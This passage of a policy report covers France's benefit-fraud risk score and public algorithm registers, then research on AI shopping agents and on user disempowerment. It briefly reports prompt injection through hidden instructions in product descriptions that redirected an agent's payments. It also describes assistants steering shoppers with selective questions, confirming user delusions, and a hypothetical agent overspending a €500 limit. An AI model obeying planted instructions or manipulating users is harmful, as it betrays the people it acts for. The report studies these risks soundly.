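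Cnaf's director, Nicolas Grivel, defended the score to the agency's ethics committee, according to minutes from Cnaf (2025). He said that benefits depend largely on what people declare, which leads to errors and fraud, and that fraud weakens the system for others. The agency also stresses that it makes little use of the score. Most of its 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic comparisons of data. Staff carried out 2.5 million on documents or in person, the kind of check that people notice. The score triggered 6.5% of these, which is still about 160,000 checks.

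In January 2026 the agency introduced a new version and published its code for the first time. The agency left out nationality, gender, address and records of how people use their online accounts, but kept income and work status, which it considers unavoidable. Anyone can now look up how much each factor counts.

One of the two main parts of the dispute is whether the score is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The agency answers that a human decides whether to open a check. In La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the claimants rely on the SCHUFA ruling and on the ethics committee's minutes, which record that staff see files in order of score and check nearly all of the top 1%. That group would be about 138,000 households. If staff check nearly every file in it, their freedom not to open a check makes little practical difference to those households.

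The claimants also argue that the score discriminates. An internal agency study found that people on several benefits, including minimum income support and an allowance for disabled children, were over-represented among the top 5% of scores. The agency told the court that the study was not reliable or significant. The claimants reply that the study covered every recipient in 2024, so sampling error cannot explain the result. France's human rights ombudsman has also told the court that the score discriminates.

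Over-representation alone does not show whether the targeting is justified. Someone whose benefit changes with her monthly income has many more chances of being overpaid than someone who gets a flat amount for two children. The agency accepts that its targeting falls more on low-income households "by construction", though less on those with no income at all. Whether this is justified should depend on how many more errors the score finds than random checks would, and on whether the agency could prevent the errors instead. Since March 2025 it has filled in many income declarations in advance, which addresses the cause of the errors.

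Some of the harm in France therefore comes from complicated rules, which produce overpayments among people who have already spent the money. The score adds to this harm by concentrating checks on the same households. Its designers also chose to look for overpayments. A check can reveal that the agency owes someone money, but staff would visit different homes if the model were built to find underpaid families.

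The new model's risk score takes into account the size and frequency of downward corrections that people make to the pre-filled figures. This may well help to find overpayments, since some corrections are false. But it is awkward for the principle, because an honest claimant who corrects a mistake in her form, as she should, may raise her own risk score.

### Are human checks any fairer?

Agencies often defend scoring by pointing out that officials have biases too, which is well documented in France. A speaker at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale quoted a Cnaf circular of August 2012 that recommended targeting people born outside the EU. The agency replied that it no longer applied the circular and now used a neutral algorithm. It declined to share the algorithm, which makes it harder for a court to review than a written instruction.

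Officials can also act on suspicion alone. In November 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) challenged another French practice, which lets police request a check on someone's benefits without having to justify the request. The group counts several thousand such checks a year. A former inspector told the group that colleagues note the number plates of cars outside a claimant's home and ask the police who owns them, usually to find out whether a woman really lives alone. These practices don't involve an algorithm, so a ban on scoring would not stop them.

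In Amsterdam, by contrast, the first version of the Smart Check software was more biased against vulnerable groups than officials were. The officials wrongly investigated women more often than men, but they appeared slightly less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. An agency cannot assume that either its software or its staff will do better until it has measured both.

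Random selection would avoid many of these problems, because everyone would face the same chance of a check and nobody would have to wonder why they were picked. Members of Cnaf's ethics committee thought in November 2025 that the agency would struggle to avoid a debate about random selection, according to minutes from Cnaf (2025). But random checks find fewer errors on average than targeted ones, so an agency would have to check more honest people to recover the same money. Checking a small random sample as well as the people selected by the score would still reveal errors the score misses.

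### Do public registers of algorithms help?

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020, and the Netherlands has had a national one since 2022. The registers are meant to let people look up which systems an authority uses and what for. According to Smart Check's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points and an employee checked the result. The entry presents the bias analysis as an advantage and defers the verdict until after the pilot, but it does not mention that the bias came back.

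In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only 5% of them in the national register. In the United Kingdom, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) similarly concludes that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect their rights.

Little evidence suggests that registers have helped individual claimants complain. Campaigners took SyRI to court, journalists exposed Rotterdam's score after a long fight for its code, and French groups obtained the agency's internal study themselves. Registers are probably more useful to such campaigners and journalists, who know what to look for and can compare cities. Even a complete register would show a claimant only that a system exists, not that it had put her name near the top of a list.

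Espace de droits, a French site run by campaign organisations, helps people request explanations, obtain data and appeal against decisions by social security offices. The AI Act's duty to notify people about high-risk systems should help more, once it applies, because people will receive the notice without having to look for it. Offices don't need to wait until 2030 to include this notice in the letter that opens a check, along with a link to the register entry, the main reasons the person was selected and the name of someone who can correct their file.

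## What happens when an AI assistant chooses or buys for someone?

Banks and benefits offices use software on the people they deal with, but a person uses an AI assistant herself and can let it act for her. Suppose the woman in the loan example asks an assistant for a quiet washing machine that costs no more than €500. A chatbot would recommend a few. A shopping agent, which can carry out several steps by itself, could also order one and pay for it.

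The assistant shapes the shopper's behaviour and determines her access to goods. It influences what she wants, for instance by telling her that a quiet motor is worth an extra €80. It also decides which shops and machines she sees, since she will probably never look at the ones it leaves out.

Many people already use AI for shopping advice. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 46% of EU consumers used AI tools to discover products and 63% used them to compare offers and learn about features. Busch wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Some forecasts cited in the paper predict that agents will handle 10% to 20% of online purchases by 2030.

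### One purchase in five steps

| Step | What she can understand | What she can choose | What she can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The questions the assistant asks, but not those it leaves out | How much to tell it | Her budget and requirements |
| Search | Perhaps which websites it visited | Another assistant, or her own search | Little, though she can name shops to include |
| Ranking | The reasons it gives, which may not be the real ones | Which features matter most to her | Instructions, which may have only a partial effect |
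| Recommendation | The products it shows her | One of them, or none | She can ask for more options |
| Payment | The seller and price, if it asks her first | Whether to approve each purchase or set a limit | Cancelling or returning the machine |

She has the most control at the beginning and the end. In the middle, the assistant might find 200 machines, of which 40 meet her requirements, and show her three. She can't tell whether it dropped the other 37 because of their reviews, their position on a web page or a commission that their makers didn't pay.

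An assistant can influence a purchase while it is still asking what the shopper wants. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to examine how an assistant's questions could serve a seller. If the assistant asks about noise but never about repair costs, it can steer the shopper towards an expensive quiet model without saying anything false. When the assistant recommends products, the risk is open persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which involved 2,012 people, chatbots that argued for sponsored e-books got many more people to choose them than ordinary search placement did.

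### What the agents buy

Researchers can study the ranking step by giving an agent the same products many times and changing the details. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick one for a typical customer. For each of eight kinds of product, they created 500 versions of the page with random positions, labels, prices, ratings and review counts.

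All three models favoured the top row, though they differed on the columns. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position did not reduce the bias much, and it persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of data.

Labels mattered too. The table shows what happened to a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

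| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The marketplace awards the "Overall Pick" label, so it keeps a good deal of influence over customers who never visit its website. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a seller that gained the label could more than double its price without losing sales. The drop for sponsored products may do little to limit the influence of advertising, because sponsors usually pay for a place near the top of the page and could easily gain more from that position than they lose from the label.

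The agents also made mistakes. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Preferences also changed without warning. An update switched Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference from the bottom row to the top, so a customer who had learned to correct for the old bias would then have been correcting in the wrong direction.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which both customers and businesses used AI agents. It had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The customers' agents searched, asked questions, received offers and paid. For the strongest models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a business's place in the search results hardly affected the choice. But every model strongly favoured the first offer it received,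 accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, so a restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying slightly sooner than from improving its food.

More options made the results worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers represented by GPT-5 got 44% less benefit, while those represented by GPT-4o got only 4% less. GPT-5 was run with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more.

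### Do newer models still do this?

Stronger models seem to have largely stopped choosing whatever comes first on a list. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels in 3,600 tasks, each with the hotels listed in two orders. Only five models, all small and available for anyone to download, nearly always chose the first hotel. GPT-5.4 and other capable models consistently weighed price against quality.

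They weighed them differently, however. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms for an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini for $393. Models from the same company also differed. For a room at about $250, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 more for one extra point on a ten-point review scale, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, would pay $500 more. If a provider moved a customer to a smaller model to save money, she could end up in more expensive hotels without knowing why. Even the thriftiest of these agents paid more for good reviews than studies suggest people do, though those studies measured it differently.

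Other biases remain. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how agents choose software tools, a similar task. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second-listed tool in 74% of trials. A "sponsored" label made most models less likely to pick a tool, but four out of five still chose the labelled tool more than half the time when its description was written to persuade them.

Sellers can also influence agents with a single sentence. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, added sentences such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of two matched products, then raised its price until the agent chose it only half the time. The most effective sentence offset a price increase of about 21%, which would be about €85 on a €400 washing machine. Most of the models tested were older, such as GPT-4o.

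These newer tests presented the options together, so they don't show whether agents still take the first offer in a negotiation. Companies have also replaced GPT-5.4 and the other models with more capable ones, which may behave differently.

### Would she notice a bad deal?

A small experiment with real goods suggests that she might not. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100, let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. After a short interview about what each person wanted, the agents negotiated by themselves and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

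Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 was the fairest score.

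Instructions gave people less control than they might have expected. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices, once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that those people set. The model each person was given mattered more, and participants didn't choose it. They were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, so the gaps could be larger or smaller in an ordinary market. A shop would probably have more to gain than a colleague from a customer's agent being weak.

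### Where assistants help

The same research contains good evidence in favour of assistants. In the Microsoft simulation, Bansal and colleagues found that agents based on leading models got better results than picking the cheapest business with the right menu would have. The agents could ask about things the menu left out, such as parking or outdoor seating. When the search gave them three well-matched businesses, the best agents came close to the ideal result. Most participants in Anthropic's experiment said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites research in which shops' own AI assistants increased sales and reduced returns, which suggests that at least some customers got products that suited them better. However, it also cites a study in which negotiating agents overspent.

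Assistants could be even more useful for reading. Busch points out that EU law overwhelms consumers with long lists of information, while an agent can read everything and pick out what matters to one person. It could also read the privacy policies that few people have time to read. An agent might weigh privacy risks against benefits for its user, a task Solove thought hard to automate.

An assistant could explain a loan contract in the same way, or tell a claimant which benefits she has missed. None of these experiments tested either use, and mistakes would do more harm than buying a noisy washing machine. If an assistant wrongly told her that she didn't qualify for housing benefit, she might not apply, and no official would see the error.

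Busch also expects agents to resist some tricks that work on people, such as countdown timers and messages that shame customers for saying no, though he calls this benefit plausible but unproven. In the mock shop, labels claiming that only a few items remained made one model slightly less likely to choose an item and had no clear effect on the other two. But sellers can use tricks that work only on software, such as hidden instructions in a product description. In the Microsoft simulation, such instructions often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

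### Handing over judgement

People also ask assistants what to believe, whom to trust and what to write to a partner. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied such requests in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

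A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each problem. An AI model rated every relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". A conversation counts as severe if, for example, the assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, or the user lets the assistant make decisions in many parts of her life.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software development.

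The researchers also looked for signs that something had actually gone wrong, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures probably exclude people who never returned to complain.

However, rates this low are sensitive to false alarms. If the rating model wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would explain about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against human ones and found that over 95% were within one level, which supports the overall pattern more than the rate for the rarest category. If the rate is right, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

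In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, people rated those with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. This is a problem for companies that train assistants on users' approval, because users may reward answers that leave them worse informed. The ratings could also mean that some people like to defer, which they are entitled to do.

Researchers disagree about whether losing a skill is itself a harm. *Why we turn to AI systems*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that mental capacities weaken when people stop using them, and that AI should support people's judgement instead of replacing it. Sharma and colleagues do not consider someone disempowered if she forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS, unless the skill was essential to seeing the world accurately or acting on her values.

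If someone's AI agent buys her a washing machine, she would find out that it had chosen badly by comparing machines herself. That makes the skill useful, even though it looks like one that most people could happily lose, like navigating by the stars. She could keep enough of it by checking an occasional purchase, or she could rely on a consumer organisation that tests agents as it tests washing machines.

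### Who is bound by the purchase?

Suppose the agent orders a machine for €700 despite the €500 limit. According to Busch, EU consumer law offers little specific guidance on whether the customer, the agent's provider or the shop should bear the loss. The answer will often depend on national contract law. The shop can argue that it received a normal order and didn't know about the limit, while the customer can argue that she never agreed to pay €700.

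Her most practical protection is the right to withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. She may have to pay to send the machine back. The right doesn't cover some things an agent might buy, such as a hotel room for a particular date.

She might also rely on the rule about order buttons. An online shop must make sure that a consumer explicitly acknowledges her duty to pay, usually by clicking a clearly labelled button, or the contract does not bind her. It is unclear whether an agent can acknowledge this for her. Some agents exchange data directly with a shop's computers without using a button. Busch raises the possibility of equivalents to buttons for agents, such as a data connection for cancelling orders.

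### Paid rankings and divided loyalties

If shops pay for a better place in an assistant's recommendations, the provider probably has to disclose the payments. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that conceal paid placement. It also requires businesses that let consumers search for products from several sellers to explain the main criteria used to rank the results. Busch thinks the rules on ranking criteria are worded broadly enough to cover AI agents.

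The Digital Services Act's rules for feeds are less certain to apply to AI assistants. An assistant must offer the option of recommendations without profiling only if it counts as a very large online platform or search engine. A person might therefore be able to turn off profiling in her social media feed but not in the assistant that does her shopping.

Disclosure also works differently when software reads the label for the customer. In the mock shop, the agents saw the "sponsored" label, but a customer who got only the final choice would not. The disclosure rule would help her only if the assistant passed the label on.

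A company that runs both an assistant and a marketplace has a conflict of interest even if no shop pays it, because it has a reason to favour its own products. The Digital Markets Act restricts such favouritism in gatekeepers' designated services but doesn't cover other providers. Busch suggests a duty of "loyalty by design", combined with disclosure of any commercial relationship that could influence a recommendation. This duty would suit agents well, because customers who have delegated the work of comparing products can't be expected to check the comparison for bias.

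### What authorities said in 2026

European authorities have mostly explained how existing law applies. Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) reports that guidance from the British competition authority treats a business's AI agents like its human staff under consumer law. A shop therefore can't blame its chatbot for a false promise. The guidance is clearer about agents that work for businesses than about agents that work for customers.

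iubenda's *AI agents are shopping on your behalf* (2026), from a company that sells privacy compliance tools, lists several other statements from the first half of the year. In February, the Dutch data protection authority warned of major security risks in autonomous agents. The British authority for data protection described an agent that can spend up to a set amount and must ask before going above it.

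Spain's data protection authority went into the most detail, in a 71-page guide. It advises that an agent should never combine input that nobody controls, access to sensitive information, and the ability to act without human supervision. An agent that reads shops' websites, has access to the customer's card number and pays without asking her combines all three.

Asking her to confirm each payment would remove the third and make it easier to show that she had agreed to pay. But if the confirmation screen showed only one washing machine and its price, she would learn nothing about the 39 other suitable machines, so the screen should at least show her a cheaper alternative and whether anyone had paid for the recommendation.
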